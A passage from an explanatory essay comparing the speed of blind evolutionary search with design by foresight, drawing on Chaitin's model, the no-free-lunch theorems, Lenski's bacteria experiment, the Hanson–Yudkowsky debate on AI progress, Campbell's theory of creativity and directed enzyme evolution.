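| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 1 million to 1 billion | 1,000 |

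Exhaustive search tries every possible organism and ignores what came before. An intelligent designer adds 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and each trial determines one digit. Random evolution keeps its gains as the designer does, but it has to wait for the right mutation. The chance of drawing mutation k is a little less than 1/k, so the average wait for it is a little more than k trials. The waits add up to roughly 1 + 2 + 3 + … + N, or about N²/2, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly.

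In this model, foresight speeds up the search by a polynomial factor, between N and N². That is tiny compared with the exponential gap between guessing and accumulation, but it can still be decisive in practice. If each trial took a day, the designer would get 1,000 digits in under three years, while random evolution would need at least 2,700 years.

Chaitin's assumptions help both blind search and the designer. Mutations with short descriptions are more likely in his model, even if they change the whole organism at once. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) points out that the process would take exponential time if every mutation were equally likely, so much of the blind search's speed comes from favoring short descriptions. The test of fitness also requires an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. A later version for programs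 with limited resources, described in *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021), needs about N² (log N)² mutations, which makes the oracle a less serious objection. The designer always knows which mutation to try next. No engineer knows that much, so a real one would fall somewhere between the last two columns of the table.

### What prediction adds

The most obvious use of prediction is to throw out bad ideas before testing them. Suppose one idea in 1,000 works and each test takes a day, so that testing at random takes 1,000 days per success. A designer who can reject 99 percent of the bad ideas beforehand, while wrongly rejecting half of the good ones, needs only about 21 days of testing per success, nearly 50 times fewer. But the designer has to think up 2,000 ideas for each success, so the method saves much time only if thinking up and screening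 an idea is much faster than testing it. A designer who rejects good and bad ideas at the same rate still needs 1,000 tests per success.

Prediction also lets a search cross valleys, where every small change makes a design worse but a larger change would make it better. Arthur uses a word puzzle to show how the available routes can restrict a search. The task is to turn HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at every step. One solution is HEAD, HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL, TAIL. TEAL has two letters in the right place, and no single-letter change produces an ordinary English word with three. The step to TELL brings no gain, so a search that accepts only improvements would stop at TEAL. Someone who knows the dictionary can plan the whole route before making a move.

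Wider gaps are much harder for blind search to cross. If five characters of the weasel line had value only when all five were right, a blind search would have to find all five at once, which takes an average of 27⁵, or about 14 million, trials. Ten such characters would take about 200 trillion. The advantage of foresight here grows exponentially with the number of parts that must change together, unlike in Chaitin's model, where every useful mutation helps immediately. A gradient doesn't help at the edge of a valley, because it describes only the immediate surroundings and points back the way the search came. Blind search can cross narrow valleys by luck, for example when the carrier of a slightly harmful mutation survives long enough for its descendants to acquire a second mutation that makes the pair useful.

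An engineer crosses a valley by working out how several new parts would fit together and then building them all at once. The prediction becomes less reliable with each untested part. If each of ten parts has a 90 percent chance of working as expected, independently of the others, all ten will work together only about 35 percent of the time, so the engineer would need about three attempts on average. But if each part had only a 10 percent chance, the average would be ten billion attempts.

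Knowledge from one problem can also shorten the search on the next. An animal inherits solutions almost entirely from its own ancestors, whereas an engineer can copy a part from an unrelated machine. The experiments by Malladi and colleagues depended on this kind of reuse, since random perturbation worked only when they phrased each new task to resemble the model's original training text. The perturbations were blind, but the model already contained a great deal of knowledge about language, which is why so few directions mattered.

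### The no-free-lunch theorem

Reusing knowledge helps only if the old and new problems have something in common. In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which covers problems that don't. Under the theorem, all black-box search methods perform equally well on average across every possible way of scoring a fixed set of designs (McDermott, 2019, *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*). A black-box method sees only the scores of the designs it has tried, and the comparison doesn't count repeat trials of the same design.

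An example with three paper planes shows why. If each plane flies either well or badly, there are eight possible combinations. If a test shows that plane A flies well, four combinations remain, and plane B flies well in two of them. If A had flown badly, B would still fly well in two of the remaining four. Testing A therefore gives no information about B, so no rule for choosing the next plane is better on average than any other. The same reasoning applies to any number of designs and scores. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) points out that even a method designed to move toward worse scores does as well on average as one designed to move toward better ones.

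This average covers a vast number of problems that nobody will ever face, so it doesn't show that selection, gradients and human expertise are no better than guessing on the problems people do face. Twenty yes-or-no choices give about a million possible designs. A rule that marks each design as good or bad is a list of a million marks, and nearly all such lists are random noise that nobody could describe in less space than the list itself. On those problems, every method does about as well as guessing. McDermott distinguishes them from a much smaller number of problems whose scores help guide a search toward good designs, and from deceptive problems whose scores mislead it.

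Real design problems usually give useful hints, because similar designs tend to have similar scores. A paper plane with one fold moved by a millimetre flies about as far as before. Under a sharper version of the theorem, all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the designs always produces another problem in the set. Shuffling the distances flown by all possible paper planes would give near-identical planes very different distances, and no such problem exists in the real world. The condition therefore fails, so some methods can be better than others. The theorem also doesn't cover an engineer who reads a program's code or a method that uses its gradient, because neither treats the problem as a black box.

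McDermott and Wolpert disagree about what follows from this. Wolpert argues that we can show real problems are special without showing which method suits them. A method does well only to the extent that it matches the problems it is used on, so anyone who recommends one is making an assumption about the world and should state it. McDermott replies that ordinary search methods already have a suitable assumption built in, and that researchers needn't justify it again for each problem. Their dispute is more about the burden of proof than the mathematics. On either view, one method could beat another on every problem that people care about, so the theorem is no argument against AI systems outperforming both evolution and engineers, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

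Wolpert also suggests that researchers could record how various search methods performed on past problems and train a learning system to predict which will do best on the next. Such a search would improve its own match to the world with use, which is a modest form of the feedback that recursive self-improvement requires. But a no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning, so past cases cannot help predict new ones unless some regularity in the world links them. A system trained on a thousand aeroplane designs may search efficiently for the next aeroplane but have no advantage in designing a drug.

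## What the history of life shows about speed

Mathematics can set limits on selection under stated assumptions, but finding actual rates requires observation. Some of the best measurements of natural selection come from twelve flasks of bacteria.

### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski put nearly identical *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, into twelve flasks and let them evolve. Each day researchers move 1 percent of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply 100-fold, which takes about 6.6 generations, and then run out of glucose. They reproduce without sex, and new mutations supply all the variation. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive and grow in competition with their descendants.

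The Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025) reports that its bacteria had reached 82,500 generations in November 2025. At the usual pace, they would have reached about 85,000 by December 2026. Texas Scientist's *A 75,000–Generation Contrast* compares the first 75,000 to 1.5 million years of human evolution. The comparison is right for the number of generations, at 20 years per human generation, but the amount of design that evolution produces in a generation varies. The bacteria are still single cells, and nearly all of them still live on glucose.

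The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Lenski (2017), in *What is adaptation by natural selection?*, reports that a typical population gained about 70 percent in fitness over 50,000 generations. Fitness here is a population's growth rate in competition with a reference strain, divided by that strain's growth rate, so it doesn't measure how well the bacteria do alone. *The stagnation paradox* points out that evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows in its own flask. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, reanalysed the data with a second measure of fitness and found the same long-term trend, although which populations were fittest depended on the measure.

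*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) tested whether fitness was approaching a ceiling by comparing two curves fitted to the first 50,000 generations. One curve levels off at 1.70 times the ancestor's fitness. The other is a power law, which keeps rising but ever more slowly, with fitness after t generations equal to (0.00515t + 1)^0.095. In more than 1,100 new competitions, fitness rose by 5.1 percent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The curve with a ceiling predicted a rise of 1.3 percent, and the power law predicted 3.9 percent.

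Improvement without a ceiling can still be very slow. Under the power law, two-thirds of the gain over 50,000 generations came in the first 10,000, and the bacteria will take about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, to become twice as fit as their ancestor. Improvement slows partly because a helpful mutation adds less to a bacterium that is already well adapted, and partly because, without sex, lineages with different helpful mutations compete instead of combining them. The slowdown may also be less smooth than the curve suggests. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* describes a sharp drop in the rate of improvement between about 15,000 and 20,000 generations, when the pattern of useful mutations across the genome also changed.

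Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation rates, which changed the search process itself. The higher rates sped up improvement only slightly, and several of these populations later evolved lower rates again because extra mutations are mostly harmful.

One population also gained the ability to feed on citrate when oxygen is present, which *E. coli* normally can't do. The medium contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron, and has about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) recounts that bacteria in one flask began feeding on citrate in 2003, after about 31,000 generations, and the flask became visibly cloudier.

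Billions of mutations had occurred in each population, so a shortage of mutations did not cause the delay. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. An accidental duplication finally placed a copy of it beside a control sequence that works in oxygen.

In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) investigated why this took so long by inserting the active gene into the ancestor and 23 later strains. It raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1 percent, close to the smallest difference the test could detect. It was harmful in 11 of the later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20 percent. So the change would probably have helped a little from the beginning, but other mutations helped more, and bacteria with those mutations took over. Some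 of them then acquired mutations that made the change harmful. It succeeded only after competition had eased, in a lineage where it was helpful again. Even then the bacteria needed a further mutation to use all the citrate. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* notes that another common laboratory strain would not have needed that further mutation, so part of the delay may be due to Lenski's choice of strain.

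Leon and colleagues made the crucial change deliberately, without waiting 31,500 generations. But they knew what to build because the bacteria had already evolved it, and copying a known solution is much easier than finding one.

### The human brain

No one can rerun human evolution from frozen samples, so the evidence about brains is much weaker. Worden applies his limit of about one bit per generation to brain evolution. Animals have gone through roughly 100 million generations since complex brains appeared more than 500 million years ago. If a tenth of a bit per generation went to the brain, the most complex brain contains at most about 10 million bits of design. The human brain has been expanding rapidly for about two million years, or 80,000 generations at 25 years each. At the same rate, that adds 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte. Even a full bit per generation would add 80,000 bits, less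 than 1 percent of the total.

Worden concludes that human brains contain more circuits than those of other primates but hardly any new kinds of circuit, and that language must have reused existing abilities. This conclusion depends on the limit, which does not hold in general when selection acts on many existing gene variants at once. The number of bits in a change also doesn't determine how much it matters. One mutation that makes a brain grow for longer could have a large effect on an animal's abilities.

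Yudkowsky uses the same history to ask whether better minds become harder and harder to build. If they did, each step up should have taken much longer than the last. But the step from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, to the larger-brained *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern people took only 1.8 million. The process also didn't require vastly more brain tissue, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees'.

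Yudkowsky's other argument is based on the brain's energy use, which is about 20 percent of the body's total. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains would have shrunk to save energy as they became more efficient. They grew instead, and Yudkowsky infers that better design made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

These arguments are stronger evidence against very steep diminishing returns than for increasing ones. Yudkowsky concedes that selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors came to depend on it, so the apparent acceleration may reflect stronger selection rather than easier progress. If people strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a slight mental advantage could also have led to far more offspring than its practical use would explain. Growth in brain size also appears to have stopped, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people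 do now.

Worden and Yudkowsky also disagree about what improved. Worden thinks it was mainly the brain's size, while Yudkowsky thinks it was mainly the algorithms. He argues that an organ's size can evolve quickly, so enlargement alone should not have taken millions of years. Fossil skulls can't resolve the disagreement because they show a brain's volume but very little about how it worked.

### Brains or culture

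*Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, and people began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Almost all technology beyond stone tools and fire dates from the period since then, which is too short for evolution to redesign the brain much. Yudkowsky mentions a 2007 claim that human genetic change had sped up as much as 100-fold since farming began, but suspects that much of that change concerned things like diet and skin colour. Culture is the obvious alternative explanation for the new technology, because people pass on what they learn and each generation starts with more knowledge than the last.

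This weakens the argument that human evolution shows how much smarter machines could achieve. People have been to the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but people are also far more numerous and can talk to one another. If most of the difference comes from being able to accumulate knowledge at all, a species can make that gain only once. A mind that exceeds ours by as much as ours exceeds a chimpanzee's might then achieve much less than the comparison suggests.

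Yudkowsky replies that culture depended on better brains, since chimpanzees who could share everything they knew would still never understand algebra. People may also have only just begun to benefit from shared knowledge, because speech is slow and students spend years learning what others already know. AI systems could copy whole skills. The printing press brought large gains long after speech and writing, which is hard to explain if there was only one threshold to cross. This shows that better ways of sharing knowledge can bring large gains more than once, but it doesn't show that smarter individuals would too.

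Quintin Pope, the machine learning researcher who estimated how often brains update, argues that culture caused a jump in human abilities that we shouldn't expect AI to repeat. In Pope's account, brains always learned much faster than genes changed, but nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Human abilities rose sharply once culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI developers already keep what their systems learn, so they have no comparable loss to remove. If Pope is right, the human jump reflects an unusual bottleneck in biology and is a poor guide to how quickly AI can improve.

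### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias how to apply this history to machines. Yudkowsky argued that the way things get designed has changed more than once. Natural selection built brains, which could design things in a new way, and culture then let many brains build on one another's work. Each time, the speed of the old process was a poor guide to the speed of the new one. He thought an AI able to redesign itself would be another such change.

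Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) illustrates this with two imaginary observers who have watched evolution but never seen intelligence. The sceptic guesses that brains might be 50 percent faster than natural selection. The believer guesses that in another billion years, brains may be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. Even the believer's guess is far too cautious. But as one reader commented, the story makes a sudden break seem possible but doesn't show that one is likely.

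Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, with many parties making, copying and trading them. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse in the 1960s as part of a plan to build tools that would help build better tools. Many of Engelbart's ideas caught on, but his laboratory never gained a large lead over others. Hanson still expected rapid change. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's 1998 prediction of a world economy with a doubling time between a month and a year.

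Much of the dispute is about whether innovations spread. According to another comment under the dialogue, humans left chimpanzees behind because chimpanzees couldn't acquire the genes behind human brains. Among people, innovations spread through imitation and communication, which limits how far the first to have an idea can get ahead. Yudkowsky agrees that this is why the leading national economy doesn't pull far ahead of the others, and why China, which could import existing knowledge cheaply, grew faster than Australia. But AI projects might be more like separate species if their designs were too different to exchange parts and their developers kept the best methods secret. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, a seven-day lead is decisive.

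We can't infer from fossils or economic history how quickly AI methods will spread between companies. Even if Hanson is right about that, AI could improve very fast, because an industry that shares its innovations can speed up as a whole.

### Moravec's ten-million-fold ratio

In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the most complex nervous systems had doubled in size about every 15 million years since animal life diversified some 550 million years ago. The computing power of robot controllers was doubling every year or two. Moravec concluded that artificial minds were evolving ten million times as fast as natural ones had, which is the ratio of 15 million years to 1.5 years.

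The biological doubling time in this ratio depends on the starting point. At one doubling every 15 million years, 550 million years contain about 37 doublings, enough to get from a single nerve cell to over 100 billion. Early animals with complex eyes, such as trilobites, must have had many more than one nerve cell. If they had 100,000, reaching 100 billion took only 20 doublings, one every 28 million years, and the ratio rises to nearly 20 million. If the count covers only the last five million years, when our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold, each doubling took 2.5 million years and the ratio falls below two million.

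A bigger problem is that robot controllers didn't double their own power. Engineers designed the chips and companies built the factories, but Moravec counts their work as the machines' own evolution. Those engineers also had brains that took natural selection hundreds of millions of years to produce. His ratio therefore compares human-directed development with natural selection, and doesn't show whether machines would design faster than people. It also measures size and computing power rather than quality of design. A computer with twice as many identical chips can do twice as many calculations, even if its design includes no new ideas.

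### Rerunning evolution on a computer

Since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, a fast enough computer could in principle do the same by simulating evolution. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines this idea, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates the computing power required. About 10²⁵ nerve cells are alive at any time, a large share of them in insects. To simulate, in one year, a billion years of evolution with that many cells, a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The range is wide because nobody knows how much detail each simulated cell would need.

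Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She estimated that all the nervous systems alive at any one time perform roughly 10²⁵ operations per second, and multiplied this by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since nerve cells appeared to get a total of 10⁴¹ operations. A million chips performing 10¹⁵ operations per second each, about the speed of a leading AI chip in the mid-2020s, would need about three trillion years to do this many. Both estimates cover only nervous systems, so simulating the animals' surroundings would require more computation.

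Copying evolution by brute force is therefore not feasible, but evolving intelligence need not take that much computing. Most of the animals in these totals were not ancestors of humans, and selection favoured whatever helped them breed, which was often not intelligence. A programmer could select for intelligence directly. Nobody knows by how many factors of ten this would reduce the computing needed. Cotra gave only 10 percent weight to the hypothesis that training transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) would take as much computing as evolution did.

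The totals could also be too low, because Earth may have been lucky. Intelligent beings always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it fails to evolve almost everywhere else. Yudkowsky explains Shulman and Bostrom's analysis of this problem by imagining many people who each have five hours to open five locks. Every lock takes at least ten hours on average, and some take a hundred. The few people who open all five will have spent about as long, on average, on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, so their times don't show which locks were hardest.

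A step that evolution took fairly quickly on Earth might succeed on very few planets. But such lucky steps should be spread roughly evenly over Earth's history, and the few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern people are probably too short to include one. The origin of life and the first many-celled organisms are more plausible candidates. Yudkowsky adds that a step that is hard for evolution may not be hard for an engineer.

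Developers built today's AI systems by using gradients to train them on enormous amounts of human writing, not by rerunning evolution. The results prove there are shortcuts, but people found those shortcuts and supplied the writing.

### Birds and aeroplanes

A faster designer doesn't necessarily produce better designs. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that intelligence may not be far superior to evolution, because aircraft are still far less energy-efficient and manoeuvrable than birds and insects. An eagle, for example, can seize prey on a mountain slope or from under the surface of the sea. By the essay's own figures, however, aircraft do better on lifting power. A harpy eagle can lift a little over three-quarters of its body weight, while a Boeing 747 freighter can take off with nearly its own empty weight in cargo and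 fuel.

Readers replied that comparing small flyers with large ones is unfair. If an animal becomes ten times as long without changing shape, it weighs 1,000 times as much, but its limbs are only about 100 times as strong because strength depends on their cross-section. Small animals therefore have an advantage that doesn't come from better design. Readers also called flight a selective example, since cars, trains and boats carry people faster and for longer than any animal could.

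The objection is strongest on agility, where large aircraft are worse than birds, but it concerns the quality of the designs, not how long they took. Insects have been flying for more than 300 million years, whereas people went from the first powered aeroplane to the Moon in 66. Engineers can also reach designs that evolution almost never finds. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which has evolved only a handful of times, including in a molecular machine that supplies cells with energy. An animal gains little from part of a wheel, so evolution rarely reaches a whole one through gradual changes, but an engineer can plan the whole wheel in advance.

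## How much human design relies on trial and selection

Inventors can plan some designs in advance, such as a wheel, but others take trial and error. Thomas Edison tested many materials for a lamp filament, and they often failed at least one requirement, such as lasting long enough. If much human design works like this, the usual contrast between human foresight and blind evolution is too simple.

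### Campbell's theory

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that new knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them and keep the ones that do. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) points out that Campbell's article didn't cite Darwin. The philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar theory of invention in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*.

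The theory addresses an old puzzle about problem solving. People have a problem to solve only if they don't already know the solution, so they can't tell beforehand which idea will turn out to be right. Existing knowledge can narrow the choice, but any step beyond it has to be a guess.

Campbell's theory rests on four premises, which Cziko (1995) quotes in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*. The first is that every genuine gain in knowledge depends on blind variation and selective retention. The second is that this process needs a source of variation, a consistent test and a way of keeping what passes, and that variation and retention conflict because too much change destroys what the search has already found. The third is that the many shortcuts that save people and animals from trying everything contain knowledge that came from earlier trials. The fourth is that each shortcut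 involves some trial and selection of its own.

Cziko illustrates the shortcuts with a blind man looking for the way out of an unfamiliar house. With only his hands, he must feel along the walls and may trip over furniture or fall down the stairs. With a cane, he can test the space ahead more safely. With a device that measures distances by infrared light and turns them into tones, he can search a whole room without moving. He still doesn't know where the door is when he points the device, but each trial is now quick and harmless. In Campbell's theory, thinking is a similar shortcut, because people can try out actions in their heads before risking them in the world.

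### Blind does not mean random

A variation can be blind without being random. A radar beam sweeping the sky is blind, because it points in every direction whether or not an aircraft is there, but it isn't random, because it follows a fixed circular path. Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender, used to treat the two words as equivalent but now considers that a mistake.

Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian ‘blind’ hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings that the debate often confuses:

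- Random variation, in the strict sense, makes every possible change equally likely.
- Undirected variation means that a change is no more likely to occur because it would be useful.
- Unjustified variation means that whoever makes the change doesn't know in advance whether it will work.

Genetic mutations are undirected, but they are not strictly random. Some parts of the genome mutate more often than others, and ultraviolet light raises the rate, but an animal in a cold climate is no more likely than one in a warm climate to get a mutation for thicker fur. By contrast, an engineer's hunch may be much more likely to be right than a random guess, though it remains unjustified until someone tests it.

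Simonton treats blindness as a matter of degree. The quantity v, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much an inventor knows beforehand about an idea's usefulness. When James Watson used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA fit together, he had four possible combinations and knew that one must be right, so v was about 0.25 for each. He could have narrowed the search further with known regularities in the proportions of the bases, but he didn't use them. Most design falls between a mutation, where v is 0, and a routine calculation, where v is 1.

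### The objection that guesses are guided

Stein and Lipton (1989) remark in *Where Guesses Come From* that if scientists' guesses were random, it would be a miracle that astronomers usually propose hypotheses about asteroids rather than steroids. Kronfeldner's main example is the nineteenth-century chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both to produce the idea and to judge it, so a promising idea was more likely to occur to him than a useless one. Mutations are not biased towards useful changes in this way. Experts also tend to do better than novices on problems that need creative solutions, although this could partly be because they are better at judging ideas rather than producing them.

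Campbell accepted that most hypotheses are "wise" but wanted to know how they became so. Stein and Lipton answer that the rules of thumb guiding a scientist's guesses are mostly survivors of earlier trials. They compare these rules to a half-formed wing, which may have helped an animal trap insects long before its descendants could fly. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that guidance that works must come from either luck or earlier selection.

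This may well be right about where knowledge comes from, but it doesn't make today's search any longer. Suppose that knowing two centuries of tested rules lets a chemist succeed in ten trials, where a blind search would need a million. The chemist needs only ten, however many past failures went into those rules. Kronfeldner concludes that the two sides largely agree on the facts and disagree mainly about whether to describe them in Darwinian terms.

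The theory may also be true by definition. Simonton rates the creativity of an idea as (1 − p) × u × (1 − v), where p is how likely the idea was to come to mind initially, u is how useful it was, and v is how much the inventor knew beforehand about its usefulness. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that works well (u = 0.9) and began as an informed hunch (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41. If the inventor was certain the idea would work, it scores zero. Creative ideas must therefore be at least partly blind, but only because the formula counts surprise as part of creativity. In *Universal Selection Theory*, another chapter of the same book, Cziko replies that a theory can be true by definition in one form and still make testable claims in another.

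Even if every creative idea is partly blind, the formula doesn't show how much of design is creative in this sense. Someone who uses the quadratic formula needs no trials, and engineers reuse many solutions that are nearly as reliable. Simonton once derived a more testable prediction, that the share of a person's works that succeed doesn't depend on how many the person produces. Several studies challenged it, and Simonton now says that the prediction misapplied Campbell's theory, which concerned trial ideas in the mind rather than finished works. That defence makes the theory harder to test, because ideas that people silently discard are difficult to count.

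Gabora (2013) objects that selection requires rival designs judged by the same standard, whereas a creator's standard can change with each attempt. Gabora gives the example of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*, in which making one sketch affected how he judged the next. This is a good reason not to treat a series of sketches as a generation of competing animals. The objection matters less in engineering when the requirements stay fixed, as they do for a lamp that has to burn for a certain number of hours.

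### Improving a wheel without understanding it

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how far people can improve a design they don't understand well. They asked French university students to speed up a wheel rolling down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight the students could move to any of 12 positions, so there were 20,736 possible wheels.

The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone except the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their results. Students earned more when their own wheels and the next student's did well, so they had a reason to pass on good designs.

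The wheels averaged 123.6 metres per hour on the last try of the first student in each chain, and 145.7 on the last try of the fifth. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the later students closed roughly 70 percent of the gap the first students had left.

After their tries, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The answer depends on whether the weights are close to the axle, which makes a wheel easier to spin, and whether an off-centre weight starts in the right position to give it a push. The first students in the chains scored 4.6 out of 10 on average and the fifth students scored 4.5, both somewhat better than guessing on this test. The students' understanding had not improved, although the wheels had.

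In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, while 32 received one that covered a single property and 18 received something irrelevant. Those with a theory about one property understood it better than students without a theory, but understood the other property worse. They also tried a narrower range of wheels, which probably kept them from noticing what their theory left out.

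The students did not search blindly, however. The researcher Olivier Morin points out in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided moving the weights in ways that would reduce both acceleration and speed. Derex's team also found that the students had useful intuitions about where to put the weights. Robert Boyd, one of the experimenters, accepts that intelligence plays some part but still thinks the evidence favours gradually accumulated improvements as the main explanation for complex technology.

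In a partial replication in 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues found that understanding did increase as the wheels improved, so the original finding that understanding stays flat is less secure than the finding that the wheels get faster. Neither experiment shows that people could improve a jet engine this way. The wheel had only four moving weights, and each run took about half a minute, so mistakes had little consequence.

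### Engineers who choose random changes

Some engineers use random variation deliberately. The best-known example is the directed evolution of enzymes, for which the chemical engineer Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. Each is a chain of amino acids, usually drawn from 20 kinds, whose order determines how the chain folds and what it does.

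In the 1980s, Arnold tried and failed to redesign subtilisin, a bacterial enzyme, to work in solvents other than water (Quanta Magazine, *Three Biochemists Win Chemistry Nobel for Directing Evolution*, 2018). Arnold explains in the Nobel lecture, *Innovation by Evolution* (2018), that researchers could make any change they liked but couldn't predict which changes would help, because they knew too little about how a gene's sequence determines what an enzyme does.

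In *Tuning the activity of an enzyme for unusual environments*, Chen and Arnold (1993) describe how they used random changes to solve the problem. They copied part of the subtilisin gene under conditions that caused occasional errors and put the copies into bacteria, so that different colonies made different versions of the enzyme. They tested the enzymes on plates containing a milk protein and the solvent dimethylformamide. An enzyme that still worked in the solvent digested the protein and left a visible halo around the colony. Chen and Arnold picked the colony with the largest halo, copied its gene with new errors and repeated the process. They ran three rounds and screened about 4,000 colonies in total.

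The final enzyme had ten changed amino acids. In 60 percent solvent, it was 256 times as efficient as the natural enzyme. Chen and Arnold began with a variant that already combined four helpful changes from earlier random searches, so the three new rounds produced only part of that gain. In 40 percent solvent, where they compared all three enzymes, the starting variant was nearly 50 times as efficient as the natural enzyme, and the three new rounds raised its efficiency about threefold.

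Arnold could not explain how the changes helped, and could not have planned them. But all ten were in loops on the enzyme's surface, near where it catalyzes reactions. Chen and Arnold suggested concentrating future mutations there, which would leave far fewer possibilities to test.

Although the mutations were random, people chose the starting enzyme, designed the test and used more solvent as the enzyme improved. The test mattered because, in Arnold's words, "You get what you screen for." There are thousands of ways to change one amino acid in a protein and millions of ways to change two, but Arnold's group could test only a few thousand variants in each round. The method therefore depended on accumulating small improvements, and useful traits often appeared in fewer than ten generations. Building only on the winner of each round was efficient, but it could lead to a dead end that another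 variant would have avoided.

Random mutation was even less likely to create a new kind of chemistry from nothing. In 2012 members of Arnold's group noticed that some enzymes that transfer oxygen form an intermediate resembling one chemists use to transfer carbon. They gave such enzymes a synthetic ingredient and found that the enzymes could carry out a reaction unknown in biology. Their knowledge of chemistry had led them to a starting point that blind search might never have found. Random mutation and screening then made the enzymes better at the reaction in ways the chemists couldn't have predicted.

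### When trials are worth more than theory

According to *Engineering proteins for nonnatural environments* (1995), directed evolution by random mutation can work even when researchers understand an enzyme poorly, as long as they have a convenient way to screen the results. This suggests that variation and selection matter most where prediction is poor and testing is cheap. The rolling wheel also fits this description. Bridges are the opposite case, because engineers can calculate the loads quite accurately and nobody could afford to build 4,000 bridges and keep the best. Where prediction is poor and testing is expensive, as with many new drugs, neither design nor selection works well and progress is slow.

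A few examples can't establish this pattern, especially since chemists chose directed evolution for problems that suited it. If the pattern holds, designers should need fewer trials as knowledge improves, but they will still have to test the designs they choose.

Machine-learning models are beginning to have this effect on enzyme engineering. In the original method, researchers used each round mainly to pick the best variant and learned little from the rest. A model can learn from every variant they measure. It then predicts how well untested variants will work and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Researchers next make and measure a mix of promising variants and variants whose results would most improve the model, then retrain it on the results.

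In 2025 Jason Yang, Arnold and colleagues reported using this approach to change five amino acids in an enzyme. The effect of each change depended on the others, so it was hard to reach the best combination by adding one improvement at a time. The 20 possibilities at each position gave 3.2 million combinations, far too many to test individually. Three rounds of laboratory experiments raised the yield of the desired product from 12 percent to 93 percent.

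AI models can now design some working enzymes from scratch, which goes well beyond what Arnold thought chemists could do reliably in 2018. Many of the designs don't work, so researchers still make and test them in batches.

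## Experiments with evolutionary search in computers

Directed evolution in a laboratory is slow because researchers must grow bacteria and measure enzymes in every round. A computer can produce, score and select designs unattended. In the 1990s such searches relied on random changes, but today's best-known systems use language models to propose the changes. The experiments therefore give some idea of how much informed proposals improve on random ones.

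### An evolved circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search run on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells that software could rewire by loading a string of bits, and Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner controlled by 1,800 bits. The circuit had to distinguish a low tone from a high one, holding its output at five volts for one and zero for the other. The task would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task impossible.

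The search started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. Thompson's program produced the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, making an average of 2.7 random changes to each new string.

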